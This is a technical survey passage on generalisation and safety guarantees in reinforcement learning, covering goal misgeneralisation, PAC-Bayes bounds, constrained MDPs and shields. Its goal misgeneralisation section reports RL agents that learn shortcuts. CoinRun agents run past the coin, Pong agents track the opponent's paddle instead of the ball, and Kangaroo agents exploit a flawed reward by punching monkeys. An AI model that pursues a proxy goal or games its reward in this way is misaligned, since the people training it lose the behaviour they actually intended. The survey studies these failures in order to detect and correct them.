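These results also suggest that the enlarged grids are an easier test than they appear, because a robot that perceives only the neighbouring squares meets much the same situations in a large grid as in a small one. In a maze, for example, it can learn to keep a wall on its right, which works at any size. The large grid is outside the training range only for a policy that sees the whole grid.

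In the parking task, both kinds of policy did poorly in spaces tighter than those used in training. State machines succeeded from 26% of starting positions in the training spaces and 16% in the tighter ones, while neural networks succeeded from 86% and 18%. Success fell by 10 percentage points for the state machines and 68 for the networks, although the networks still did slightly better in the tighter spaces.

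Two of the 30 state machines solved all 100 tests in the tight spaces, and none of the 15 networks did. This stricter measure favours the state machines, but the evidence is weak. If networks succeeded as often as state machines, there would be about a one in three chance that none of the 15 would pass all 100.

### Fewer inputs and gentler optimisation

In racing and on the grids, much of the advantage credited to programs came from having fewer inputs or from optimising less aggressively for the training task. A small programming language tends to impose both. The NDPS accelerator program reads only two of the car's 29 sensors, so it can't pick up accidental patterns in the other 27. A network normally uses every input it receives, and it is usually better than a program at maximising reward on the training track, even when that means driving in a way that only works there.

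A designer can give a network the same advantages by removing inputs or changing the reward. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) reports the related result that networks generalised significantly better on Procgen tasks when they learned which relations between parts of the state to ignore. A person who removes inputs by hand has to know which ones the task requires, but so does the designer of a small programming language.

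### A maze that requires memory

Rajabpour and colleagues leave open the possibility that programs have an advantage. They argue that researchers should test programs on problems that need something networks struggle to learn, such as a queue (an ordered list of items waiting to be handled). Their example is a maze with few walls and corridors two squares wide. The robot can't reach the goal just by following a wall, so it needs to remember where it has been.

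A network with memory was trained on mazes 20 squares wide. Over 30 training runs, it averaged a return of only 0.09 on mazes of that size and 0.11 on mazes 100 squares wide. FunSearch, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to raise its score, was also tested. After 21 rounds, it produced a program that solved every test maze of both sizes.

The program uses breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm. It lists every square one step from the robot, then every square two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal. It stores the squares it still has to examine in a queue. Nothing in the algorithm depends on the size of the maze, so it generalises to any size by design.

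This comparison has several weaknesses. The program comes from a single run of FunSearch, and breadth-first search very likely appeared many times in the language model's training data. Breadth-first search also jumps between squares that may be far apart, which a robot can't do while exploring. The program avoids this by reading the positions of all the walls and the goal from the simulator and planning the whole route before the robot moves.

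Rajabpour and colleagues say the agent in this task senses only the squares around it, so the program probably had much more information than the network. They had criticised earlier comparisons for giving the two kinds of policy different inputs. A fairer test would give both policies the full map or make both explore.

### Flappy Bird with different physics

New situations can also differ in their physics. In Flappy Bird, the player makes a bird flap upward or lets it fall so that it passes through gaps between pipes. Ahmed and colleagues tested three controllers that a language model had written for the normal game on eight modified versions, with changes to gravity, drag, flap strength, pipe speed or gap width.

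Without any adjustment, all three controllers survived the full test of 20,000 steps under four of the changes:

- stronger gravity
- gravity that increases partway through an episode
- drag that depends on the bird's speed
- narrower gaps.

The one controller that Ahmed and colleagues print in full suggests why. At every step, it reads the positions of the bird and the pipes and calculates the centre of the next gap. If the bird falls faster than usual, it takes less time to reach the height that triggers a flap, so the controller reacts sooner. The code contains no value for gravity that would become wrong if gravity changed.

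The other changes included a different flap strength, a different pipe speed and reversed gravity. Where a controller failed, Ahmed and colleagues kept its code fixed and refitted only its numerical parameters, using feedback from the changed game. This restored full survival in three of the five cases they count and lengthened survival in the other two. Because the programs needed this feedback to recover, the results show that they adapt easily, not that they generalise.

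Refitting the controller's numbers couldn't restore successful play under reversed gravity. Its rules have the form "if the bird is too low, flap; if it is too high, wait". Waiting works only because the bird then falls, and under reversed gravity it rises further instead. Refitting can change what counts as too high, but it can't swap the actions, so someone would have to rewrite the rules.

Ahmed and colleagues report these tests only for their own controllers. A neural network trained on the normal game might also have handled some of the same changes, so the study doesn't show that programs transfer better than neural networks.

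### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

A policy may stop working in a new situation, like the networks that crashed on new tracks. In goal misgeneralisation, the policy keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. This happens when two goals lead to the same behaviour in training, so the policy earns the same reward whichever one it pursues.

In CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, the agent has to reach a coin, which is always at the far end of the level during training. Agents can therefore learn to run to the end, and when researchers moved the coin, agents often ran past it. *HackAtari* (2024) cites CoinRun as a sign that generating varied levels may not be enough. More levels would not have helped, because the coin was in the same place in all of them.

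A readable policy can reveal such a mistake before it causes a failure. For example, Marton and colleagues found that the DistShift tree had no test for the goal. Pong provides stronger evidence, because the readable policy there revealed a flaw that nobody had reported before.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents called SCoBots, which choose actions in three stages:

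1. List the objects on the screen with their properties, such as position and size.
2. Calculate relations between the objects, such as distances and speeds, using functions that people have chosen in advance.
3. Use a decision tree to choose an action from these values. The tree comes from a small neural network, which the researchers convert with VIPER.

Tracing the tree's decisions in Pong showed that it compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The opponent's paddle may be a more reliable guide than the ball because their heights have a correlation above 99% and the ball flickers on the screen.

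Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible while it continued to play. The SCoBots' scores fell to the level of random play, as did those of ordinary neural networks that play from the screen image. Reading the SCoBots' policy had therefore revealed a weakness that unreadable networks shared. Importance maps, a common method of explaining networks by highlighting the parts of an image that affect a decision, had missed it. They marked the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from a good player, but they don't show how the network uses each object.

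To fix the flaw, the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the agent. The new agent played well whether or not the opponent was visible. Kohler and colleagues later edited the same shortcut out of their Pong program.

An agent can pursue an unwanted goal because its training reward is flawed, which is different from goal misgeneralisation. In the game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but the agent can earn more training reward by staying at the bottom and punching monkeys. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward based on the distance to the joey, and their agents then completed the level.

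Similar shortcuts may be common. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested trained agents on about 30 variations of 17 Atari games. They mostly chose variations that make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged, so that a lower score would not just reflect a harder task. In Freeway, for example, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and in one variation all the cars stand still. In a variation of Space Invaders, the player's shields move sideways by one to three pixels.

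Every type of agent lost a significant part of its score across the variations. SCoBots lost the least, about 20%. IMPALA, which uses a more complex neural network than the other agents that learn from images, still scored above expert human level on average.

For comparison, 128 people each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes and then played the original and a variation. Blüml and colleagues report that people adapted far better than the agents.

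The smaller loss for SCoBots doesn't prove that readability helped, because people selected the objects and relations they use as inputs, and the Karel experiments show that better-chosen inputs can also help an unreadable network. A network that learned the right goal may also score lower, because some variations change the colours of objects and it may no longer recognise them.

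## Guarantees that cover unseen environments

Testing a policy on new tracks or levels doesn't show whether it will work on the next one, but for the factory machine, algebra gave a minimum return at every wear rate. For larger problems, researchers can prove that a policy works in every environment in a family if they can describe the whole family precisely. If they only have example environments, they can treat these as a random sample and calculate how well the policy will do on average in new environments from the same source. The policy may still fail in some of them.

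### One policy for many environments

The dtPaynt tool of Andriushchenko and colleagues searches for a small decision tree for a single known model. *Policies Grow on Trees* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2024) instead analyses families of up to hundreds of millions of models. In its example, a robot has to carry coffee across a slippery room to a desk, and a chair may stand in different places. Each chair position gives a separate MDP. They all have the same states and actions, but the same action can have different results in different MDPs.

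The method produces a policy tree, which tests which environment the robot is in, unlike a decision tree policy, which tests the current state. Each leaf holds either a complete policy that provably works in every environment sent to it or a note that no policy works in any of them. Suppose the robot must reach the desk with a probability of at least 99%. If the chair is in the upper left of the room, the robot goes round by the bottom right corner. If the chair is on the right, it follows the left wall. If the chair is near the entrance, no policy reaches 99%.

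To build the tree, the algorithm starts with the whole family and takes these steps:

1. Solve a game in which the robot chooses each action and an opponent then chooses which member of the family determines the result. If the robot still reaches the desk with the required probability, its policy works for every member and becomes a leaf.
2. Otherwise, let the robot make both choices. If it still falls short, no policy works for any member.
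3. If neither check settles the matter, split the family in two and repeat the steps for each part.

The first step is a proof because the opponent could pick the same member every time, so the robot does at least as well in any fixed environment as it does in the game. But the opponent can also switch members during a run, which makes the game harder than any real room. Suppose a chair blocks either the left or the right route. The opponent can put the chair on whichever route the robot takes, so the robot loses. The second step is also inconclusive, because the robot would win if it could place the chair itself. Splitting the environments by chair position produces two halves that are both easy.

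The algorithm always finishes with a correct tree, and in the worst case it splits the family into single members. The table shows six of the fifteen families that Andriushchenko and colleagues tested. The last column compares the method's speed with that of solving the members one by one, and the values for the first four families are estimates.

| Family | Members | Members with a working policy | Policies found | Time | Speed-up |
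|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| obs-10-9 | 400 million | 100% | 2,672 | 275 s | 1,166 |
| dodge-3 | 94 million | 100% | 246 | 1,453 s | 1,129 |
| rov-100 | 20 million | 47% | 69 | 728 s | 52 |
| uav-work | 2 million | 99.5% | 6 | 118 s | 86 |
| virus | 70,000 | 83% | 515 | 413 s | 0.7 |
| rocks-6-4 | 7,000 | 100% | 2,238 | 108 s | 0.2 |

For dodge-3, solving the members one by one covered only 3.7% of the family in 24 hours. The numbers of policies are small partly because a final step merges policies that don't conflict. For rov-100, this step reduced about 38,000 policies to 69.

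In the rocks-6-4 family, a robot delivers coffee to four desks whose positions vary. A single policy that visits every square would work for all 7,000 members, but the method can't find it, because the opponent keeps moving a desk off the robot's path. The method produces 2,238 policies and takes five times as long as solving the members separately.

The guarantee also assumes that the robot correctly identifies which member it faces. In the coffee example, it scans the room on entering. If the scan gets the chair's position wrong, the robot may follow a policy from the wrong leaf, and the proof for that leaf doesn't apply to the actual room.

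### From small instances to huge ones

Some families have no largest member. A network protocol, for instance, can have any number of stations, and the number of states soon becomes too large for any solver. Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *1–2–3–Go! Policy Synthesis for Parameterized Markov Decision Processes*, get policies for such cases in three phases:

1. Choose a few small instances. One or two are often enough.
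2. Compute an optimal policy for each with a model checker, and record its action in every state that it can reach.
3. Fit one decision tree to all the records. Where the instances disagree about a state, the majority decides.

The tree then applies to an instance of any size. In one of the paper's examples, an agent must pass through a chain of blocks with two positions each. From the smallest instance, the method learns a tree with one test, under which the agent moves on from the first position and leaves the block from the second. The same tree is optimal for 10¹⁵ blocks, where a table of the policy would need about two quadrillion rows.

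Only the policies for the small instances are proved optimal. The tree extrapolates from these to larger instances, and nothing guarantees that it will do well there. Its performance can sometimes be checked afterwards. Once the tree has fixed every action, only chance remains, and the resulting model is easier to analyse than one in which a solver must still choose the actions. Azeem and colleagues calculated the tree's exact value in all but four of the instances they tried. But when the optimum is unknown, this value doesn't show how much better another policy could be.

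The trees were close to optimal in 13 of 21 test cases. One model, based on the Mars Exploration Rovers, has a size parameter n and a probability x. A tree learned from n = 1 and x = 0.01 succeeded with probability 0.20 at n = 21,000, which was optimal. Its success probability was also 0.20 at n = 55,000, where the model checker ran out of time or memory. But when x was raised to 0.89 at a small n, the optimal success probability rose to 0.67 while the tree's stayed at 0.20. The best actions are different at the higher x, and the tree can't switch to them because it has no test for x.

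Extrapolation also failed when every new component mattered. In one model, stations shared a network channel, and the goal was for all of them to send their messages without a collision. The tree had learned from two and three stations, so it couldn't test the state of a fourth or fifth. With five stations, it succeeded with probability 0.05, compared with an optimum of 0.70. Even with three, it reached only 0.52, compared with an optimum of 0.86.

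Some of the successes are less impressive than they look. In the dining philosophers problem, where philosophers at a round table share forks, both the tree, which had learned with four philosophers, and a policy that chose its actions at random were guaranteed to reach the goal with 34.

### A statistical bound for new environments

Nobody can list every room a robot might enter or every object it might have to grasp. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) adapts PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), which predicts how well a classifier will do on new data. It treats each training environment as a data point and the policy's cost there, between 0 and 1, as the error.

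The method learns a probability distribution P over policies, and the robot draws its policy from P. Before looking at the training environments, the designer must choose a starting distribution P₀, which can be a rough guess. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of N training environments:

average cost in new environments ≤ average cost in training + √((KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N)

KL(P‖P₀) measures how far training has moved P from P₀. Training minimises the whole right-hand side, so P moves further from P₀ only if the fall in training cost outweighs the effect of a larger KL term. This makes the policy less likely to fit details specific to a small training set.

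Suppose there are 50 candidate policies, P₀ gives them equal probability, and training selects one of them. KL(P‖P₀) is then ln 50, or about 3.9. Let δ be 0.01, and let the chosen policy crash in 8% of the training environments. The next table shows the guarantee for this example alongside the results of a real experiment.

| Training environments | Square-root term | Guaranteed success, example | Guaranteed success, experiment | Measured success, experiment |
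|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.240 | 68% | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.080 | 84% | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.026 | 89% | 90.4% | 91.7% |

In the experiment, a simulated robot drove among 20 to 40 cylinders at a constant speed and steered using 20 distance readings. Its 50 candidate policies differed in how strongly they turned away from obstacles at different angles. Majumdar and colleagues measured its success in 100,000 new environments. More training environments hardly improved the robot's driving, but they brought the guarantee much closer to the robot's true performance. The guarantees are stronger than in the worked example partly because the researchers used a tighter form of the inequality.

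The method also works for neural networks. With 2,000 training objects, a simulated robot arm had a guaranteed success rate of 70.6% at grasping new objects, and it grasped 82.0% of 1,000 test objects. A network trained without the square-root term had a success rate of 78.0% and no guarantee.

Majumdar and colleagues then flew a small drone around real obstacles. The guaranteed success rate was 88.6%, and the drone succeeded in 18 of 20 flights. With so few flights, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The guarantee applied only to simulated environments like those in training, so it did not cover the real flights, though their agreement with it is encouraging.

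Such bounds cannot rule out rare failures unless N is very large. Suppose one of 50 policies never crashed in 10,000 training environments. Even the sharper inequality would guarantee only a crash rate below about 0.14%, or one in 700. A separate test in 10,000 fresh environments without a crash would support a limit of about 0.05% at the same confidence, because those environments played no part in choosing the policy. The PAC-Bayes bound has the advantage of using the same environments for both training and the guarantee.

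The basic bound requires new environments to come from the same distribution as the training ones. Majumdar and colleagues also derive a version that holds when the distribution changes, provided the KL divergence between the two distributions stays below a known limit. They trained a robot among mostly small obstacles and tested it among obstacles whose average radius was 0.11 metres larger. With 5,000 training environments, the guaranteed success rate was 80.3%, compared with 93.0% when the distribution was unchanged. The measured rate was 91.8%. They could calculate the divergence because they had designed both distributions, which is rarely possible outside a simulation.

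### Safety proofs with parameters left open

An average success rate is a weak guarantee for a train that must stop before a fixed point on the track. Engineers know the train's equations of motion but may not know exactly how strong its brakes are. A proof that assumes the weakest possible brakes would be safe but make every train slow. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proves safety once, with the unknown quantities left as symbols, and lets the agent fill in better limits on them as it learns.

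In their train example, the driver or learned policy commands an acceleration u, and the train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown constants. The strongest braking command is −B. If θ is at least θ_min and φ is at most φ_max, the train can always slow down at a rate of at least θ_min B − φ_max. At speed v, it can therefore stop within a distance of:

v² / (2(θ_min B − φ_max))

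The shield allows a command only if the train could still brake in time afterwards, and otherwise applies the brakes. The proof holds for all values of θ and φ within the limits.

Suppose a train is travelling at 20 metres per second with B = 1. If the only known limits are that θ is at least 0.6 and φ is at most 0.1, the shield has to allow 400 metres for braking. If measurements raise the lower limit on θ to 0.9, the shield needs to allow only 250 metres, so the train can keep its speed for longer. Nobody has to repeat the proof, because it includes a check that tighter limits can never turn a safe state into an unsafe one.

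Because the sensors are noisy, a new limit has a small chance of being wrong. The designer sets a total allowance for such errors, and each new limit uses up part of it. Once the allowance runs out, the limits stop changing but still protect the train. Feng and colleagues prove that the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the total allowance.

The proof would fail if the agent could take many measurements and keep only the most favourable ones. The part of the agent that selects measurements therefore never receives their values and can't reuse a measurement at a later step.

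Choosing which measurements to combine is harder when estimating the track's slope, because the slope changes from place to place. Averaging many measurements reduces the noise, but those taken further away are less informative about the slope under the train. Feng and colleagues trained the agent to make this choice. It did about as well as the best fixed rule, both on irregular tracks with accurate sensors and on smoother tracks with noisy ones.

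They compared adaptive shields with shields whose limits never change and with agents that had no shield. The table shows average returns after training.

| Task | No shield | Adaptive shield | Fixed shield | Training crashes without a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
| Train on varied, irregular tracks | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
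| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

No agent with a shield crashed during or after training. The theorem predicts this when the simulator fits the model, so the returns are more informative. Learning the limits recovered much of the reward lost with a fixed shield. In the bridge task, a robot with a fixed shield never learned to cross the river, because it couldn't update its knowledge of where the bridge was. With an adaptive shield, the robot learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge.

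The shields added at most 15% to the training time, since most of the work happens beforehand. An expert has to write the model and the rules for updating the limits, and some of the proofs need human help. The designer must also anticipate the form of each unknown. Brakes that weaken as they heat up would violate the assumption that θ is constant, and the shield could then allow a command that leaves too little room to stop.

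## Limits on average cost, shields and projection layers

Feng and colleagues' shield needs a model of the train to check every command before the train carries it out. Most research on reinforcement learning with constraints uses a weaker limit, which needs no model and allows unsafe actions if they are rare enough on average.

### A budget for average cost

In a constrained MDP, each step has a cost as well as a reward. The cost might be 1 whenever a robot touches an obstacle and 0 otherwise. The designer sets a budget d, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return J_R among those whose expected total cost J_C stays within the budget:

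maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route through a restricted area, with a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, or a slow route around it, with a reward of 6 and no cost. The average cost per trip must not exceed 0.3. The best policy takes the fast route at random on 30% of trips, for an expected return of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 6 = 7.2. This satisfies the constraint, although the robot still enters the restricted area on those trips. A policy that always makes the same choice has a return of at most 6, because always taking the fast route would exceed the limit. An ordinary decision tree has one fixed action per leaf, so its return would be 1.2 less than the best policy's.

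For a small known model, linear programming finds the best policy, since the budget is just one more linear inequality on the state-action frequencies. For larger problems, researchers usually use Lagrangian training, which turns the cost into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, the multiplier:

J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The agent changes its policy to increase this quantity, while the training algorithm raises λ when the measured cost is over budget and lowers it, though never below zero, when the cost is under budget. In the example, the right value of λ is 4. The fast route is then worth 10 − 4 = 6, the same as the slow one, so any mix of the two gives the same value. Here λ is also the extra return per unit of added budget, so raising d from 0.3 to 0.4 would raise the return by 4 × 0.1 = 0.4.

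But training may not settle at the right value. If λ is slightly below 4, the fast route looks better on every trip and the cost jumps to 1, while a λ slightly above 4 drops the cost to zero. *SGPC* (2026) says oscillations near the budget are common in Lagrangian methods, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a policy may break its constraints while the multiplier is still adapting.

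Setting a fixed penalty by hand is no easier. In *OptLayer*, Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017) trained a simulated two-joint arm to reach a target without touching an obstacle. With a collision penalty of 20, the arm rushed to the target and sometimes hit the obstacle, which only started a new episode. With a penalty of 1,000, it stayed near its starting position instead of reaching for the targets. Penalties of 100 and 200 led to similar rewards, but 200 led to half as many collisions.

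In 2017, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried to keep the policy close to its budget throughout training. Their method, CPO, looks for the update with the largest predicted gain in reward, under two conditions. The predicted cost must be within budget, and the new policy must stay close to the old one, because the predictions rely on data from the old policy. They proved that the expected cost after an exact update is at most:

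d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

Here δ limits how far the policy can move in one update, γ is the discount factor, and ε is the largest change in expected future cost that following the new policy for one step could cause in any state. The bound can be very loose. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, it allows the cost to exceed its limit by about 1,400ε. The practical algorithm also only approximates the exact update. In *SteinGate* (2026), CPO's cost stayed close to or above the limit during training on four simulated tasks.

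### How often trained policies exceed the budget

A policy can meet a limit on average cost and still exceed it in individual runs, as with the delivery robot. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) therefore measured both the overall average cost and the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*. The table shows their results for a simulated robot that steers to a goal among hazards, with a budget of 25 per episode. They trained each method three or four times and tested each policy for 100 episodes. The Lagrangian methods add a multiplier to a standard learning algorithm, while FOCOPS, like CPO, restricts each policy update.

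| Method | Return | Average cost | Average cost of worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

Four of the five methods exceeded the budget even on average, which is the limit they are trained to meet. CPO stayed within the budget but achieved very little. A low cost may just mean that a robot does less. On a simulated Formula One task, *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) points out that cost rises with the distance driven, so a method with a lower cost isn't necessarily safer.

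Tetteh and Fleming then tried four ways of tightening the constraint, including penalising the predicted cost of the worst cases and telling the agent how much of its budget was left. None brought the worst 10% of episodes within budget. As the penalties grew, the return fell towards zero, but those episodes still cost about 130 or more.

The results were better on tasks where robots run under a speed limit. In the two running tasks whose worst episodes had the highest costs, several methods brought the worst 10% of episodes within budget without a collapse in return. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that this is possible when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. In the navigation tasks, safe episodes either earned little reward or were too rare.

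The choice of method also matters. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani et al., 2026) compared seven methods on eight simulated tasks and found that none was best on all of them. It also found that agents still mostly fail to learn safe policies from camera images. On a car navigation task, *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) reports a violation rate of 0.48% for its own method and 6.56% for a competitor. The lower rate came with a lower return, 28.61 instead of 30.71.

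### Shields that keep harm avoidable

A classical shield enforces safety at every step. Before the agent starts, an algorithm uses a model of the environment to find the safe states, from which the agent can avoid harm for ever:

1. Start with every state that isn't itself a bad state.
2. Remove any state in which every action could lead out of the remaining set.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing left to remove.

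While the agent runs, the shield allows an action only if every possible next state is safe. Otherwise, it substitutes an action that meets this condition.

A shield would have prevented the crash of the robot that started 9 metres from a wall. At speed v, that robot needs v(v − 1)/2 metres to stop, so a state is safe if the wall is further away than that. After two steps, the robot is 6 metres from the wall at speed 2. Its policy's next action is to accelerate, which would leave the robot 3 metres away at speed 3. That state is unsafe because stopping would take all 3 metres, so the shield makes the robot brake instead. The shield doesn't need to correct the policy again, and the robot stops 2 metres from the wall.

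As Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, explain, a classical shield has two guarantees:

- Safety: an agent that starts in a safe state never reaches a bad one, whatever its policy.
- Minimal interference: if a policy would never reach a bad state anyway, the shield never changes its actions.

The shield interferes minimally because it blocks an action only if that action could lead to a state from which the agent can no longer be sure of avoiding harm. A policy that takes such an action isn't completely safe.

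Both guarantees depend on the model. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pump in a mine. The pump must run when the water is high and stop when there is methane, which could explode. The shield's model assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no action satisfies both rules, and the shield's behaviour is undefined.

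Their system detects such events, pauses the agent and repairs the specification. It first weakens the assumptions about the environment. If no shield can satisfy the rules under the new assumptions, it weakens the rules too. The agent can then continue, but its guarantee may be weaker than the designer wanted.

### What changes when some risk is acceptable

When actions have random outcomes, many useful ones carry a small risk, and a classical shield may block nearly all of them. In one of Heck and colleagues' tests, an agent sought rewards in a slippery corridor with a pit, and the classical shield allowed only 2% of its actions. A designer may therefore accept a limited risk, such as a 20% chance of a crash in each run.

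A simple approach is to apply this limit to each action separately, but Heck and colleagues give a counterexample. An agent passes three places. At each of the first two, it can choose a safe action or a risky one that causes a crash 10% of the time. At the third, it has a 10% chance of crashing whatever it does. If it takes one risky action, its total risk of crashing is 1 − 0.9² = 19%, which is within the limit.

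A shield allows the risky action at the first place if it assumes the agent will be careful afterwards. At the second place, the risk of crashing from that point onwards is again 19%, so the shield allows the risky action there too. But if the agent takes the risky action both times, it crashes with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a Python library that automates shielding. It computes the risk of every action from a model and a safety property. The user sets a risk threshold, and the library either hides actions above it from the agent (masking) or replaces them after the agent has chosen. A companion set of grid worlds generates its own models, so the user doesn't have to build them, which is the hardest part of the work.

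In one of these grids, slippery tiles lie next to lava. Agents without a shield slipped into the lava throughout training, while agents with shields set to thresholds of 1% or 0.1% rarely did. In another grid, the shield treated a patrolling robot as an opponent that always makes the worst possible move for the agent. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded one kept getting caught. But TempestPy applies its threshold to each action, so with a threshold of 20% it would allow both risky actions in Heck and colleagues' example. So far, it also works only for small state spaces.

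### Why no shield can keep both guarantees

Heck and colleagues proved that no shield, even one that remembers the risks an agent has already taken, can always enforce a risk limit and also leave every safe policy unchanged. Their proof uses a model with five states, which could represent two roads. A coin toss sends a robot down the north or south road. On either road, it can drive carefully, which is always safe, or recklessly, which always ends in a crash. The risk limit is 50%.

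A policy that is reckless only on the north road crashes in half of all runs, which is within the limit. The same is true of a policy that is reckless only on the south road. A shield that leaves both policies unchanged must allow reckless driving on either road, so it also allows a policy that is reckless on both and always crashes.

A shield receives only the history of the current run and the agent's proposed action, so when the robot is on the north road, the shield has no information about what the robot would have done on the south road. The same argument works for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1. It doesn't apply to tools that can analyse the agent's whole policy in advance, such as the verifiers in earlier sections.

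### Optimistic, pessimistic and incremental shields

Heck and colleagues developed several shields that each keep one guarantee and weaken the other. The optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have been as careful as possible on every path it didn't take. It adds up the extra risk along the current run and blocks actions that would take the total above the allowance. It never interferes with a safe policy, but it would let the robot drive recklessly on both roads.

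The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have been as reckless as possible elsewhere. It always enforces the limit, but it forbids reckless driving on both roads even when allowing it on one would be safe. In the example with three places, it starts from the worst possible risk of 27.1% and allows no risky action until the agent lowers this to 20%. A safe action at the first place lowers it to 19%, so the agent can take the risky one at the second. Tossing a coin at the first place isn't enough, because it lowers the worst possible risk only to 23%.

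An incremental shield starts by allowing only the safest actions, then uses a log of the agent's behaviour to decide which others to allow. For each action in the log, it checks the worst policy that would be possible if the shield allowed that action after the same history. If that policy is still within the limit, the shield allows the action from then on. On the two roads, it might first allow reckless driving in the north and then have to refuse it in the south. The order of the log therefore affects which actions the shield allows, but the shield is safe at every stage.

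This kind of shield can also grow while the agent works, as long as it changes only between episodes. If it changed during an episode, it could allow reckless driving on whichever road the robot was on, and the robot would always crash.

The table shows results for agents that maximised reward and ignored safety, with a risk limit of 20%. The per-action shield limits how much risk each action can add. The incremental shield learned from logs in advance. The classical shield kept the risk at zero in all four tasks.

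| Task | Risk without shield | Actions allowed, classical | Risk, per-action | Actions allowed, per-action | Risk, incremental | Actions allowed, incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 12.5% | 2% | 12.5% | 74% | 12.5% | 97% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 77% | 47.9% | 100% | 9.7% | 91% |
| Drone, 1,859 states | 24.0% | 21% | 24.0% | 100% | 20.0% | 66% |
| Drone, 87,000 states | 91.2% | 16% | 13.9% | 92% | 20.0% | 74% |

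The incremental shield always stayed within the limit and allowed far more actions than the classical one. In the corridor, it still blocked 3% of the actions of an agent already within the limit. The per-action shield broke the limit in two tasks, but in the largest task it allowed more actions than the incremental shield at a lower risk. In these tests, the pessimistic shield was too strict to be much use, and the optimistic shield had no advantage over the per-action one.

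Speed wasn't a serious obstacle. Even the slowest shield, which updated itself between episodes, handled about 700 decisions per second. In most tasks, an incremental shield came close to its final performance after 40,000 additions from the log. However, all these shields need a complete model of the MDP, including its probabilities. The share of actions allowed doesn't show how much reward the agent loses, because a single blocked action could be the one that completes the task.

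### Projecting an action onto the allowed set

A shield can check actions one by one if there are only a few of them. Motor commands can take any value within a range, so designers often use a projection, which replaces a forbidden command with the nearest allowed one. Pham and colleagues' OptLayer does this by solving a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints:

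minimise ‖a − â‖² subject to Ga ≤ h

The network outputs â, and the robot carries out a. G and h describe limits such as the maximum speed of each joint, and they can change with the state. For example, if the network outputs commands of 3 and 1 for two motors, but their sum can't exceed 2, the nearest allowed commands are 2 and 0.

If every step of the solver is differentiable, we can also use derivatives to calculate how a change in the proposal affects the final action. Raising the first proposed command from 3 to 3.1 changes the result to 2.05 and −0.05. The first motor's command rises by half of the increase, and the second motor's falls by the same amount. An optimiser can use these derivatives to train the network through the projection.

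But if both proposed commands rise by the same amount, the result stays at 2 and 0. The gradient can therefore move the proposal along the limit, but doesn't push it back inside. Pham and colleagues added a penalty for unsafe proposals during training and left training through the layer for later work. They tested OptLayer on an industrial arm in simulation and in the real world.

A projection based only on the present can still lead to a state where no safe action remains. The robot near the wall, for instance, has to brake well before reaching it. The constraints must therefore cover future states too.

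### PS2-RL: always keeping a way back

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, solve this problem with a backup policy that can always bring the robot back to a known safe region. Their method, PS2-RL, has three steps:

1. Choose a small region around a steady state, such as hovering for a drone, and a simple controller that provably keeps the robot inside it.
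2. Train a backup policy to reach this region quickly without breaking a constraint. The policy earns β^N if it arrives safely after N steps, where β lies between 0 and 1, and nothing if it fails.
3. Keep the backup policy fixed and train the main policy through a projection layer. At each step, the layer simulates the backup policy from the current state and calculates how different commands would affect its route. It then picks the allowed command closest to the main policy's proposal.

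A command is allowed if it keeps a safe route back available. A barrier function requires the whole safe region to be verified in advance, while PS2-RL requires this only for the small region in step 1. Outside that region, PS2-RL simulates the backup policy from the current state to check whether a safe route exists.

The layer always has at least one allowed command, because the backup policy's command qualifies. The guarantee therefore holds for any main policy, however badly trained, as long as the robot starts in a state from which the backup policy succeeds.

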